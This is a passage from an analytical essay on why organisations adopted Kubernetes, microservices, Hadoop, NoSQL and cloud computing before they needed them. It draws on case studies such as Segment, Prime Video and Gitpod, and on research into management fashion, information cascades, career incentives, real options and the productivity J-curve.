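A small company does want some of what Kubernetes offers, including automatic restarts after crashes, new releases without an outage, and software that behaves the same way on a programmer's laptop as on the live server. Containers provide much of that consistency without Kubernetes, and simpler tools can restart a program on one machine. To survive the loss of a server, the company can run a copy of the program on each of two servers and send customers to whichever one responds.

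Kubernetes drew on Borg but was not just a copy of it. Burns and colleagues write that Google developed Kubernetes when outside programmers were becoming interested in containers and its own business renting out cloud servers was growing. Google released Kubernetes as free software and also offered it as a hosted service, as Kubernetes (2015) announced. Google therefore had a commercial reason to want other companies to run their software on Kubernetes.

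Google's engineers tried to make Kubernetes easier to use than Borg. Borg's configuration language had about 230 settings, mostly for Google's heaviest users. Programs on a Borg machine shared one network address and had to accept whatever port number Borg assigned them. Kubernetes gives each *pod*, a group of one or more containers that always run together, its own address, so ordinary software can run on it with fewer changes. But Burns and colleagues describe the main goal of Kubernetes as making "complex distributed systems" easier to run, and a company with one program and one database doesn't have such a system.

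### Paying for 20 cores and using three

Splitting an application into services can also make it more expensive to run. Suppose a company has 20 services, and each reserves one core but uses 0.15 of a core on average. The company pays for 20 cores and uses 3, or 15 per cent. Kubernetes will not schedule other work on the remaining 17 unless somebody lowers the reservations or installs a tool to lower them.

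The reservations may be reasonable, because a service that averages 0.15 of a core might need a whole core for a few seconds at a time. But 20 such services rarely all need one at once. If each needs a whole core 15 per cent of the time, independently of the others, more than eight need one at once only about 0.13 per cent of the time, or about two minutes a day.

| Reservation per service | Cores paid for | Share in use |
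|---|---|---|
| 1 core | 20 | 15% |
| 0.4 core | 8 | 38% |
| 0.2 core | 4 | 75% |

The services in the second row would therefore run quite well on a single eight-core machine, because Kubernetes lets a container use spare processor time beyond what it reserved, unless the administrator has set a limit. Those in the third row would not, because more than four would be busy at once about 17 per cent of the time. Real services are also less independent than this, since a lunchtime rush makes all of them busy together and one customer's request may pass through ten of them.

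A program that runs short of processor time slows down, but the system may kill one that uses too much memory, so programmers tend to reserve plenty of memory.

Verma and colleagues found that Google's own programmers also over-reserved, with most Borg programs using much less than the limits their owners had requested. Borg estimates how much each program needs and gives the rest to jobs that can tolerate interruption. About 20 per cent of the work in a median cell ran on this reclaimed capacity. In late 2013 Google tried more aggressive estimates for a week in one live cell, then a medium setting for another week. Slightly more programs ran out of memory, but Google decided the extra capacity was worth it and used the medium setting in other cells.

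These measurements are more than ten years old and come from Google, which could save millions of dollars by raising its usage a few percentage points. They suggest that over-reserving is normal even among experts. Google could use the reserved but idle capacity because it had plenty of less urgent work and software to fit that work in. A ten-person company usually has neither, but someone there could look at a month of usage graphs and lower 20 reservations in an afternoon.

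### Segment merges its services

Segment, now owned by the communications company Twilio, collects records of people's activity on websites and apps and forwards them to more than a hundred other products, such as Google Analytics. Twilio's *Goodbye Microservices* (2018) explains that the records originally waited in one queue. If one destination stopped responding, Segment's repeated attempts to reach it filled the queue and delayed deliveries to all the others.

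Segment therefore gave every destination its own queue and service, an obvious solution at the time, and this solved the problem. According to Tech Monitor, Segment recalled being "quick to embrace" microservices, like many other start-ups. The old program had been simple to operate, according to InfoQ (2020), but the separate services also let engineers see at a glance which destination was having problems.

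Problems came later, as Segment added about three destinations a month. The services shared some code, for example to find a user's name in a record, and every improvement to that code meant testing and releasing dozens of services. Engineers in a hurry updated only the service they were working on, and eventually every service had a different version of the shared code. Some destinations received a few records a day and others thousands a second, and engineers often had to add capacity by hand when a low-traffic destination received a sudden burst. Three full-time engineers were spending most of their time keeping the system running.

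Segment merged more than 140 services into one. One engineer could then release a change to every destination within minutes, and quiet destinations could share a large pool of capacity with busy ones, as in the example of the 20 cores. Twilio reports that the team made 32 improvements to its shared code while it used microservices, and 46 in the year after the merger.

That comparison is weak evidence because it counts changes without measuring their size. Segment had also replaced its queues with a new system and started recording the replies its tests received from other companies' servers. The recordings cut the full test run from as much as an hour to milliseconds, and they might have helped almost as much with 140 separate services. Twilio acknowledges that the team lacked good tools for updating many services at once.

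A bug in the merged program's code for one destination can crash deliveries to all of them. Segment accepted this serious drawback and kept microservices in other parts of its system where they worked well.

Segment had a real reason to separate its destinations, because one slow destination could delay the rest. But a small team looked after all 140 services, so it gained little from being able to release them independently. A year later, French-Owen and Noonan, both then at Segment, still thought in *Unpopular opinion* (2019) that microservices suited many companies. They also quoted a forecast by the research firm IDC that 90 per cent of applications would use microservices by 2022, which allowed for few exceptions like their own team.

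### Prime Video rebuilds one tool

Amazon's Prime Video has a tool that checks its streams for faults such as frozen pictures. The team first built it from *serverless* components, meaning that the cloud provider manages the servers, runs pieces of code on demand and charges for each use. In *Scaling up the Prime Video audio/video monitoring service* (2023), Marcin Kolny, an engineer on the team, describes what went wrong.

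One component cut each video into frames and saved them in online storage, and separate fault detectors then downloaded them. If the tool took one frame a second from each of 1,000 streams and sent it to five detectors, it would make 1,000 uploads and 5,000 downloads a second, or more than 500 million paid storage requests a day. Another Amazon service coordinated the work and charged for every step, and the tool took several steps for each second of video. The design reached a hard limit at about 5 per cent of the expected load, as The Stack's *Amazon Prime Video team throws AWS Serverless under a bus* reports.

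The team then put all the components into one program, which passes the frames between them in memory. This cut infrastructure costs by more than 90 per cent, according to Virtualization Review's *Prime Video Sparks Serverless Debate by Switching to Monolith* (2023). When the detectors outgrew one machine, the team ran several copies of the program, each with different detectors. Each copy had to repeat the expensive video conversion, but the team found this cheaper than converting the video once and storing the result.

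The story concerned one tool, though many people read it as Amazon turning against microservices. The tool had never run on Kubernetes, and the new version runs in containers under Amazon's orchestration service, ECS. Adrian Cockcroft, a former Netflix cloud architect and Amazon cloud executive, considers the new version one large microservice.

Cockcroft also defends the original design, because serverless components let a team build a prototype in days or weeks and find out what it needs. Kolny agrees that serverless components were a good choice for building the tool quickly, and says the team never designed it for a large load. The team reused much of its code in the new version, so starting small seems to have wasted fairly little work.

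Cockcroft accepts part of the criticism. Virtualization Review quotes him as saying that microservices were "over sold as the answer to everything", perhaps by vendors who wanted a simple message for selling Kubernetes. He points out that many business workloads are small and intermittent, and recommends trying serverless first for those. The Rockefeller archive's applications fit that description.

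### Gitpod leaves Kubernetes

Gitpod provides programmers with ready-made working environments in the cloud. It had 1.5 million users when it announced in October 2024 that it was leaving Kubernetes after six years. The company had long experience with the system, but it attributes most of its trouble with Kubernetes to its unusual workload.

A programmer's development environment uses little processor time while its owner reads or types, then suddenly needs a lot to build a program. If another environment on the same machine is using the processor, the programmer's typing lags. Programmers also expect to install any software they like, which requires permissions that are dangerous to grant on a shared machine. Killing a container to free memory may be harmless when it runs one of ten identical web servers, but it is much worse when somebody is working in it.

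Gitpod wrote a lot of software to work around these problems, including a program that adjusted processor shares second by second. It had to do some of this work because it started early. For example, Gitpod built its own way to give users broad privileges inside a container without endangering the machine, and Kubernetes added support for the underlying technique a few versions later.

Gitpod replaced Kubernetes with its own system but still calls Kubernetes "a fine choice" for ordinary applications. The new system borrows the idea of declaring a desired state and letting software bring it about. Gitpod was also launching the new system as a product, so it had an interest in explaining why the old one was inadequate. Its competitor GitLab chose Kubernetes for the same kind of work, partly because it runs on all the public clouds and lets customers supply their own machines (GitLab, *Workspaces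 ADR 002*).

Many of the Gitpod customers who ran its software on their own Kubernetes clusters underestimated how complicated that would be, which left Gitpod with a heavy support load. Gitpod says its new system takes less than three minutes to install.

### Use has grown

Kubernetes spread despite such complaints. In its latest survey, CNCF (2026) found that 82 per cent of container users ran Kubernetes in production (for live systems), up from 66 per cent in 2023. The figure was already 80 per cent in the previous survey, according to SC Media's *CNCF survey reveals widespread Kubernetes adoption, growing reliance on cloud-native technologies*, so growth among these respondents has slowed.

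The 82 per cent figure excludes the large group who don't use containers. SlashData's *State of Cloud Native Development* (2026), a report for CNCF, found that only 40 per cent of developers who write server software said they had used containers in the past year, or 58 per cent under SlashData's older, narrower definition of such developers. SlashData thinks some of the others use containers without knowing it, because a separate team in their company runs Kubernetes and gives them a simpler tool for releasing software. If so, the figure is low partly because those teams have hidden the complexity well.

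CNCF's respondents are also unlikely to be typical. TFiR reports that the latest survey covered 628 organisations, including companies that sell this kind of technology. CNCF advertised its 2022 survey through its own newsletters and website, although a paid panel supplied 54 per cent of the answers. SC Media reports that respondents to the previous survey averaged 2,341 containers per organisation. A few very large companies could raise that average a lot, but it is still far above the archive's ten.

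Accounts of companies abandoning microservices may also be unrepresentative. The software blogger Vivian Voss argues that many businesses make money from helping companies adopt microservices and almost none from helping them go back, so few people publicise doing so. That seems right about marketing budgets, but a famous company that reverses course, such as Prime Video, gets far more attention than one that doesn't.

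Kubernetes has become easier to use, partly because cloud providers now sell managed versions, in which they run and repair the central programs that store the desired state and schedule the work. This would have helped the small team at ThousandEyes. The customer still has to choose resource reservations, set up networking and work out why a program won't start. The archive found this hard on a partly managed service, and Gitpod found that managed services removed some difficulties but added restrictions.

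The popularity of Kubernetes is an advantage. A company can hire someone who has used it elsewhere, and that person can be useful sooner than they would be with an in-house system that few employees understand. A company can also move its containers and much of its configuration from one cloud to another, though it may still depend on the first provider's databases and storage.

Artificial intelligence is a new use for Kubernetes. CNCF reports that 66 per cent of organisations that host generative AI models use Kubernetes for some or all of their *inference* (running a trained model to answer requests). Inference resembles Google's original problem more than running a small company's website does. The processors are expensive, many teams want them, and urgent requests can share machines with jobs that can wait until night, so better scheduling may save a significant amount of money. However,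 44 per cent of CNCF's respondents run no AI or machine-learning work on Kubernetes, although CNCF calls it the "operating system" for AI.

### Wrong or only early

Kubernetes now has more users and runs more kinds of work than when many of the complaints about it began. Its use is narrow only in comparison with the sales message that every company should split its applications into microservices and run them on Kubernetes.

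Kubernetes' later success justifies some early adoption decisions more than others. ThousandEyes had a real need for it and was mostly just early. If the company started today, it could buy much of what its engineers had to build. Part of Gitpod's work also became unnecessary as Kubernetes improved, but its workload remained a poor fit, and later versions did not change the company's view.

The Rockefeller archive had too little work to need a cluster, and a better managed service would not have changed that. Segment's main difficulty was that it had too few teams for its 140 services. More mature tools would have helped it release them, but would not have fixed the shortage of teams.

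Kubernetes can still become worthwhile for companies near the break-even point if it takes less work to run. Suppose it saves a company two days of work a month through easier releases and automatic restarts. If looking after the cluster takes four days a month, the company is better off without it. If a managed service cuts that to half a day, adopting it makes sense, provided the service's fee is lower than the value of the day and a half saved. A company that adopted Kubernetes when the cluster took four days a month did so too early, even if its engineers later felt vindicated.

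Companies that own their servers can also reasonably disagree about whether to use Kubernetes. GEICO, which has hundreds of applications to spread across its own data centres and several clouds, runs it, while 37signals does not. A company with a few stable products that its staff know well has much less use for a common system like Kubernetes, even if most of its competitors have learned to run it.

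## Why adoption ran ahead of need and skill

The Rockefeller archive could have counted its containers before it tried Kubernetes, and many Hadoop customers could have checked how much data their jobs read. These facts were easy to collect, so ignorance alone does not explain why so many organisations adopted early. Researchers have suggested several other reasons, some of which would make early adoption a reasonable choice.

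### Fashion and legitimacy

Managers often cannot tell which method would work best for them, and the directors and investors who judge them usually know even less. Abrahamson argues in *Management Fashion* (1996) that such managers need to look both rational and progressive, so they adopt methods that others believe are efficient and new. He defines a management fashion as a fairly short-lived collective belief that a technique is at the forefront of progress. The belief has to be short-lived because management would not seem to be progressing if the same technique stayed at the forefront for decades.

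Abrahamson's main example is the quality circle, a regular meeting where workers discuss how to improve their product. By one estimate he cites, 90 per cent of the Fortune 500 (the largest American companies) adopted quality circles between 1980 and 1982. A later survey found that more than 80 per cent of the Fortune 500 companies that adopted them had given them up by 1987. But he thinks managers also adopt new techniques to respond to changes in markets or technology, not just because they are gullible, so a fashion can help many of them learn at once.

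An IT fashion is the same kind of belief about an information technology. Wang (2010), in *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology*, describes a study of 109 companies that appeared in the Fortune 500 between 1994 and 2003. The companies had reported their budgets for eight technologies that were fashionable at some point, including e-commerce, data warehouses and software for managing customer relationships. Wang also counted how often press articles mentioned a company together with a technology that was gaining popularity. The results for spending and for press mentions were different:

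| | More press mentions alongside a fashionable technology | More spending on fashionable technology |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation the next year | Up 0.52% for each 1% more mentions | Higher |
| Chief executive's pay the next year | Up about 0.27% for each 1% more mentions | Up about $45,000 for each $1 million spent |
| Company performance | No difference | Lower the next year, higher by the third |

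Companies mentioned in the press in connection with a technology tended to have better reputations, even when they had not invested in it. Companies involved with a technology whose press coverage had already peaked gained no such benefit. This suggests that people were rewarding fashion more than usefulness, since a technology still works after its press coverage declines.

Wang estimated that a chief executive whose company spent $10 million on fashionable technology would earn about $450,000 more the next year, however the company performed. The company's returns were typically lower that year, and the executive might have left before they recovered. Executives' pay therefore gave them little reason to wait, though this does not mean that they bought technology to raise their pay.

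Wang's results are correlations, which could arise because ambitious companies both spend heavily on new technology and pay their chief executives well. The sample included only large companies on Fortune's list of the most admired, so it probably excludes some of the worst failures. The direction of the effects is more believable than their size, because some of the estimates cannot hold over a wide range. For example, Wang associates each $1 million of spending with 0.66 extra points on a reputation scale from 1 to 10, so $14 million would take a company from the bottom of the scale to the top.

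Unlike quality circles, most of the eight technologies stayed in use after they went out of fashion. Wang concludes that IT fashion is "not entirely hype" and that large companies can benefit from it. But the study does not show whether a company that waited three years and bought a cheaper, more mature version would have done just as well without the early losses.

Fashion explains the move to the cloud better than it explains the adoption of NoSQL databases, big-data clusters or Kubernetes. A director who could not judge a database could still understand an announcement that the company was moving to the cloud. This kind of fashion explains the Guardian's choice of MongoDB less well, because few people outside its engineering team would have known or cared which database it used.

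### Information cascades

A manager who doesn't care about approval may still copy other companies because they might know something. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how this can lead sensible people to the wrong choice. In a simple version of its model, companies decide one after another whether to adopt a technology that is equally likely to be worth having for all of them or for none. Each company runs a private test that gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time. It can see what earlier companies decided, but not their test results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, it tosses a coin.

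Suppose the technology is in fact not worth having:

1. The first company has only its own test to go on, so it adopts by mistake 30 per cent of the time.
2. The second company can infer the first one's test result from its decision. If the first adopted and the second's own test is also favourable, it adopts too. If its own test is unfavourable, the two results cancel out and it tosses a coin. It therefore copies the mistake 65 per cent of the time (30 per cent plus half of 70 per cent).
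3. If the first two companies both adopted, the third adopts whatever its own test shows. The first company must have had a favourable result and the second probably did, which together outweigh one unfavourable test.

Every later company is in the same position as the third and also adopts. This is an *information cascade*, in which people follow earlier decisions regardless of their own evidence, so ten thousand adoptions may provide no more evidence than the first two.

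The first two companies both adopt by mistake 19.5 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.65), and both correctly reject 59.5 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.85). In the other 21 per cent of cases they disagree, and the third company starts again as if it were the first. The cascade is therefore wrong about a quarter of the time (19.5 / 79). The chance that no cascade has started after ten companies is about 1 in 2,500.

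Companies that follow the cascade are right about 75 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 70 per cent they would manage by relying only on their own tests. If 25 companies instead shared their test results and followed the majority, they would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

A cascade rests on so little evidence that a small amount of new evidence can end it. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention a New Mexico village where growers began planting a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old variety. The share of growers using it rose from zero in 1945 to 60 per cent in 1947, then fell to 3 per cent two years later, after the villagers decided that it tasted worse. The researchers also calculated that, with tests that are right 75 per cent of the time, publishing an average of ten results per 1,000 decisions raises the chance of ending up in the correct cascade from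 81 to 98 per cent.

Hadoop fits this model best. Buyers around 2010 could see that Yahoo and Facebook used it, but studies showing how small most jobs were did not appear until 2012. The market then collapsed within a few years, as one would expect of a cascade. But customers also had ordinary reasons to leave, including newer systems that were easier to use, so the collapse does not prove there was a cascade.

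Several of the model's assumptions fail in IT markets:

- *The technology has the same value for everyone.* A large cluster may be worth a great deal to Google and nothing to an archive.
- *Companies see only one another's decisions.* Engineers also publish results, which should help to correct mistakes, though they publish successes more readily than failures.
- *Each company has to decide when its turn comes.* A real company can wait, or try the technology on one small project.
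- *One company's adoption does not affect what another gains.* As more companies use Kubernetes, for example, trained staff become easier to find.

When other people's adoption makes a technology more useful, following the crowd can be right even if the technology is no better than its rivals. Unlike a cascade, the resulting agreement also becomes harder to overturn as more people join, which may be one reason Kubernetes has lasted better than Hadoop. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of later research, reports that people are more inclined to copy others when gathering their own evidence takes more effort or money. A company that can easily measure its own workload therefore has less excuse for copying.

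Cascades are also hard to identify because, as *Herding and Software Adoption* (Zhao, Tian and Xue, 2020) points out, researchers cannot see the private information that people in a cascade ignore. The study instead looked at whether people later stopped using an app they had adopted, presumably because someone who copied others against their own judgement is more likely to give up. Nobody seems to have done this for the four infrastructure technologies, so cascades remain a plausible but untested explanation of their spread.

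### Copying companies with different problems

Bikhchandani and colleagues also consider a case where the first company's test is slightly more accurate than everyone else's. Every later company then copies the first, regardless of its own test result. Companies after the second would be better off if the first company's test were slightly less accurate than the rest, because the second company would then act on its own result and the others could learn from its decision.

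Google and Amazon were natural companies to imitate because their excellent engineers published detailed papers about their systems. Google's success with MapReduce was strong evidence that the method worked, but it gave a company whose jobs read 10 gigabytes almost no reason to think it needed MapReduce. *Résumé-Driven Development* (Fritzsch, Wyrich and colleagues, 2021) describes "cargo cult" engineering as using a technology because it worked somewhere else, without fully understanding the reasons for it.

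This explains well why the company in Nova's example, which had a few dozen transactions a day, built its systems around software meant for enormous streams of messages. It also explains some of the enthusiasm for NoSQL among companies that could not merge their data as harmlessly as Amazon merged shopping carts.

In the original papers, Google's engineers stated how much data they had, so any reader could have compared it with their own. Small companies could benefit from copying designs that experts had already tried on thousands of machines. Copying went wrong when a company adopted a design without checking whether it had the problem the design was meant to solve.

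### Careers

Engineers may also prefer a technology because experience with it will help them find their next job. Programmers call this *résumé-driven development*. Fritzsch and colleagues surveyed 591 people about it in 2020. Some answered as people who hire, some as technical staff or students, and 97 as both.

Of the 130 people who hired, about 60 per cent said that trends influenced the technologies in their job advertisements, and 46 per cent said that applicants' expectations did. Of the 558 technical respondents, 82 per cent believed that using trending technologies at work made them more attractive to employers, but only 42 per cent thought it made them better developers.

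Applicants may be overestimating what employers want. Asked to choose, 39 per cent of the people who hired preferred applicants with experience of established technologies, and 20 per cent preferred those with experience of trending ones. The rest had no preference or could not generalise. However, 59 per cent said experience with trending technologies was important, so an applicant who knows both may well have an advantage. Fritzsch and colleagues think employers and applicants may be encouraging each other. Companies advertise a popular technology to attract applicants, and applicants then learn it because it is in the advertisements.

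A survey of beliefs cannot show whether those beliefs changed what anyone built. An engineer may think that Kubernetes would look good on a résumé and still choose it because the project needs it. Only 43 per cent of the engineers surveyed said they could freely choose their projects' technologies. When the technical respondents ranked four influences on that choice, with 4 as the most important, the system's requirements averaged 3.54 and trends 1.72. But people usually describe their own decisions as reasonable, so the ranking may understate the influence of trends.

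The most direct evidence is that about 20 per cent of the technical respondents admitted that they had at some point knowingly chosen a trending technology that was not ideal for the job. This is a share of people, not projects, so someone who did it once in twenty years counts the same as someone who does it every month. About 90 per cent of the respondents lived in Germany, and they had volunteered for the survey, so the figure may differ elsewhere.

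Career incentives probably apply most to microservices and Kubernetes, because engineers often have a say in choosing them and employers widely advertise for the skills. *Resist the Hype!* (Fritzsch, Wyrich and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical developer with too little microservices experience who splits a simple web application into 15 containers on a Kubernetes cluster. None of the engineers in the earlier cases gave career benefit as a reason, but few people would admit to it on their employer's blog. Better evidence would come from comparing teams' technology choices with their loads and checking whether poor matches were more common among engineers who soon changed jobs.

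### Suppliers, analysts and the press

Abrahamson describes consulting firms, management gurus, business publications and business schools as competitors. Each tries to notice what managers are beginning to want, present it as the latest progress and publicise it before the others do. A consultant who is late looks out of date, even if the delay was for good reasons.

Suppliers also encourage adoption because they have products to sell, as Google did with its cloud business and Cloudera did with Hadoop. They can do this without misleading anyone, by accurately describing how a product helped a large customer. But nobody is paid to tell a small company with ten containers that it may not need the same product.

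Analysts have a slightly different incentive. Steady interest in new technologies helps a firm like Gartner sell its advice, whether that advice is to buy or to wait.

*Fashion waves in information systems research and practice* (2009), which looked at publications over time, found that academic interest in information systems also came in short bursts and closely followed practitioners' interests, so academic research was less independent than it might have been. Researchers can also write about a fashionable technology to criticise it, as the 2009 comparison of Hadoop with parallel databases did while Hadoop was still gaining customers. One of its authors had a rival product to defend, which suggests that competition between sellers can produce useful criticism as well as promotion.

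These incentives show who gained when a company adopted early, but not how many companies would have waited without the promotion. That number would be hard to measure because suppliers advertise most where they already expect demand.

### Targets and late bills

Once an organisation has decided to adopt a technology, its targets can make the adoption worse. DORA gives the example of executives who tell their staff to "move 80% of apps to the cloud" by the third quarter. Suppose a team can either copy 80 applications unchanged by the deadline or redesign ten of them. A target that counts only applications moved rewards copying, even if the ten redesigned applications would have saved more money. The Cloud First deadlines gave American agencies a similar incentive. DORA suggests measuring things that the cloud should improve, such as how long a programmer waits for a server, before and after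 the move.

Targets can also rise faster than people's skills. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites research describing this problem with AI coding tools, where managers demand more output without giving programmers time to learn.

Many of the costs of a new technology appear only after the decision to adopt it. Kubernetes is free to download, so a company can start using it without the scrutiny a large purchase would receive, then spend years paying engineers to maintain it. The engineering time the Guardian spent running MongoDB would also have been hard to see in a price comparison.

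In its 2019 report, DORA noted that cloud providers show in detail what each system costs, but that the people using the systems often do not pay for them. If a team leaves $5,000 worth of test servers running over a holiday and the bill goes to a central department, the team has little reason to change. DORA recommends billing each team for what it uses. Otherwise, the department that pays may prefer the company's own data centre because its costs are predictable, even when the cloud would be cheaper.

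Costs that appear late do not always mean the adopter was careless. GEICO could not have known in 2013 what cloud storage would cost in 2021 or exactly how much data it would have. But it could have expected to keep a lot of data for a long time, because state regulators required it to.

### Early adoption as a purchase

The explanations so far treat early adoption mainly as a mistake, or as good for someone other than the company. Most research on IT adoption has instead assumed that organisations adopt more new technology, and adopt it earlier, when they have greater needs and abilities. Fichman describes this view in a 2004 essay, *Going Beyond the Dominant Paradigm for Information Technology Innovation Research*, and defends it, though he also wants researchers to look beyond it. One study of ten medical innovations in thirty hospitals explained 74 per cent of the variation in how far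 the hospitals had adopted them. Fichman's own model explained 49 per cent of the variation in how readily corporate IT departments adopted new methods of making software.

A more recent survey of American factories also found that ability matters. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.8 per cent of about 28,500 plants used any AI in 2021. Adoption was more common in plants that were large, had structured ways of managing production, or already used cloud computing and software for making predictions. Imitation alone does not easily explain this pattern, though large and well-managed companies also meet more consultants. Fichman acknowledges that researchers doing this kind of work usually assume innovations are beneficial and rarely check what happened after adoption.

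Waiting also has risks. Moser (2011) notes in *Evaluating IT Fashion Investments regarding Risk and Return* that companies that invest too late may lose customers to competitors with newer technology. A company may also learn things from an early trial that it could not learn by reading about other companies' trials.

In economics, a *real option* is a small investment that allows a larger one later. Suppose a full system costs $1 million and has a 20 per cent chance of being worth $3 million and an 80 per cent chance of being worth nothing. A company that buys it immediately loses $400,000 on average. If the company can first run a $100,000 pilot that reveals what the system will be worth, and buys only if the answer is $3 million, it gains $300,000 on average. Four out of five such pilots would show that the system is worthless, but running them is still a good decision. *Real Options and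 IT Platform Adoption* recommends this way of thinking when a technology's benefits are very uncertain and its cost would be hard to recover.

The gain depends on stopping when the pilot fails. If the company goes ahead anyway after half of its failed pilots, its average result changes from a gain of $300,000 to a loss of $100,000. *What Is Not a Real Option* (Adner and Levinthal, 2004) argues that companies find it very hard to stop. A trial can show that a technology failed with a certain budget by a certain date, but never that it would fail with six more months or in a different department. The trial's managers usually believe in it and may harm their careers by ending it. At one company interviewed for the paper, people called projects "death row" if the company had officially decided to end them but they kept surviving.

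Adner and Levinthal propose setting deadlines and stopping conditions before the trial begins. However, a strict rule may end a project that has failed at its original purpose but found a better one. They therefore think options suit well-defined investments more than open-ended exploration.

The Rockefeller archive came fairly close to treating Kubernetes as an option, because it ran a trial and stopped without committing its other systems. But the trial took much longer than planned, which made the option more expensive. GEICO moved most of its workloads to public clouds, which is too large a commitment to count as a trial.

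Waiting was also an option, and often a valuable one, because products such as Kubernetes became easier to use. ThousandEyes could not easily have waited, because it was outgrowing its equipment, but a company without an urgent problem would have lost almost nothing by waiting.

### The productivity J-curve

Poor early results are weak evidence of a mistake if a technology needs years of *complementary investments*, such as new working methods and training, before it pays off. Factories took about a generation to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to work out new layouts. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018) that such delays are normal for *general purpose technologies*, which spread through the whole economy, keep improving and lead to further inventions.

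Suppose a company's 100 employees normally produce $10 million of goods a year, and ten of them spend a year redesigning how everyone works. Output falls to $9 million with the same staff, so measured productivity falls by 10 per cent. If the new working methods are worth $1 million, the company has produced as much as before, but the statistics don't count the methods. When output then rises to $11 million, productivity appears to jump by 22 per cent, although part of the increase is a return on the earlier work. Over time, the error in measured productivity follows a J-shaped curve, dipping and then rising.

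Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2021) estimate that American productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9 per cent above the official measure if these hidden investments in computer hardware and software were counted. They infer the hidden investments from share prices. If a company's market value rises by more than it has visibly invested, they treat the difference as the value of things like better working methods. This works only if investors value companies correctly. Investors might overvalue companies that have bought a fashionable technology, and the estimate would then include the excess as a real asset.

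Some early losses are also real, not just measurement errors. Using US Census data from 2017 and 2021, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* that factories became less productive at first when they introduced AI. The factories also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs, which suggests that they were changing how they worked. Early adopters that survived the initial losses later grew more strongly on average. A manager deciding whether to adopt AI doesn't know whether the factory will survive, so the survivors' average gain is too optimistic a forecast.

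The companies Wang studied show a similar pattern, with worse performance in the first year and better performance by the third. The J-curve explains the later improvement better than fashion alone, because a useless technology would not normally improve performance. But almost any failing project can be described as being at the bottom of a J-curve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves mention the rival view that a technology's promise may be unfounded.

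The J-curve explanation is most persuasive when a company is making the complementary investments. Firms that moved to the cloud but still made programmers wait days for a server had not changed how they worked, so they had little reason to expect better results later. The explanation also applies better to cloud computing, which can affect nearly everything a company does, than to a Hadoop cluster in a business with little data.

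### Telling an error from an investment

A company's results alone don't show whether it adopted a technology too early, because a sensible trial can fail and a careless purchase can turn out well. Four other kinds of evidence would be more useful.

The first question is whether adoption followed need. If companies with heavy loads adopted a technology early and companies with light loads waited, they were probably responding to their own circumstances. The Hadoop studies, which come closest to testing this, show that many paying customers ran mostly small jobs, though some also had a few very large ones.

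When companies abandon a technology can also indicate why they adopted it. Adner and Levinthal expect companies that really treat projects as options to abandon them earlier and more often than others, and to have formal points at which they decide whether to continue. Companies that learn from their own trials should also stop at different times. If many stop together, they may have been following one another from the start, unless a shared change, such as the arrival of a better product, led them all to stop.

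Spending records would help test the J-curve explanation. A company that expects a technology to pay off after several years should be spending on training and redesign in the meantime. GEICO's account of its cloud migration describes inconsistent data and old applications still running after ten years, which looks more like a lack of investment than investment that had not yet paid off.

Finally, an early adopter needs to have done better than it would have by waiting. For ThousandEyes, the benefit of adopting early was what it earned from customers its old equipment could not have served, minus the cost of the work it later had to repeat. Benencia's account gives neither amount, so it is uncertain whether the company gained by adopting early.

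## What became of the four technologies, and whether the hype cycle predicts it

The value of early adoption depends partly on what happens to the technology afterwards. A company that struggled with Kubernetes in 2016 gained experience it could still use ten years later, but one that taught its staff to write MapReduce jobs soon had much less use for the skill.

| | Cloud computing | NoSQL | Hadoop | Kubernetes and microservices |
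|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | Demand that rises and falls sharply | More data or requests than one server can handle | Reading many terabytes on machines that often fail | Many programs, from many teams, on thousands of machines |
| Typical premature adopter | A company copying old applications unchanged | An organisation whose data fits on one server | A company whose jobs mostly read a few gigabytes | A small team with a few programs |
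| Missing capability | Applications that can release capacity, and staff to watch the bill | Staff to run a cluster, and code to replace joins and transactions | Programmers who could fit their work into map and reduce steps | People to maintain the cluster and release many services |
| Correction | Redesigning, switching off idle machines, moving some work back | Hosted services, added SQL and transactions, moves to PostgreSQL | SQL systems and shared storage took its place | Managed versions, merged services, some departures |
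| Use that remained | Very wide and still growing | Fast lookups at large scale, and flexible documents | Little, though newer systems use its ideas | The usual way to run containers on many machines |

Suppliers improved all four products, but the improvements to Hadoop replaced most of the original product. MongoDB remained a document database after it gained transactions, and managed Kubernetes still runs the same underlying software. Cloudera's customers, however, had little reason to return to MapReduce once they could query their files in SQL without it. They could also switch without moving their data, whereas the Guardian needed ten months to leave MongoDB. The technologies may therefore have fared differently partly because some were harder to leave than others.

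### Three kinds of narrowing

A technology can narrow in three senses. It can end up with fewer uses than its promoters promised, fewer than its adopters tried, or fewer than it had at some earlier date. (For generative AI, the third comparison would be with the uses it has today.)

All four technologies have fewer uses than their promoters promised. The American government replaced Cloud First with a policy that allowed other choices, and sellers of document databases stopped telling programmers they could do without SQL. But promises are a poor standard, because a seller can promise anything. Mark Raskino of Gartner gave The Irish Times the example of RFID, the small radio tags that identify objects. Promoters once claimed a huge variety of uses for the tags, but people came to use them for narrower purposes, such as tracking goods in shops and warehouses. A technology can fall short of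 its promises and still be used far more than when they were made.

A technology's range of uses shrinks only when a whole kind of use disappears, not whenever some adopters give up. Gitpod left Kubernetes, for example, but GitLab chose it for the same job. GEICO is bringing work back from the cloud, while other large companies still rent servers for similar work. Small Hadoop jobs, which one server could have done, are the clearest example of a use that adopters tried and largely dropped.

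Only Hadoop clearly has fewer uses than it once did. The other three technologies have taken on new work. Companies now run AI models on Kubernetes and in the cloud, and MongoDB's transactions, despite their early faults, made it suitable for some applications that it could not handle well before. Cloud spending, MongoDB's revenue and the share of container users who run Kubernetes have also grown, although growth alone does not prove that a technology has more uses, since a supplier could earn more money from fewer kinds of work.

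Even Hadoop's decline depends on what counts as the technology. MapReduce has almost disappeared, but companies still process very large amounts of data on clusters. The same history would therefore count as a failure if the technology is defined as "MapReduce", but might count as a success if it is defined as "big data".

### Cloud and big data on Gartner's chart

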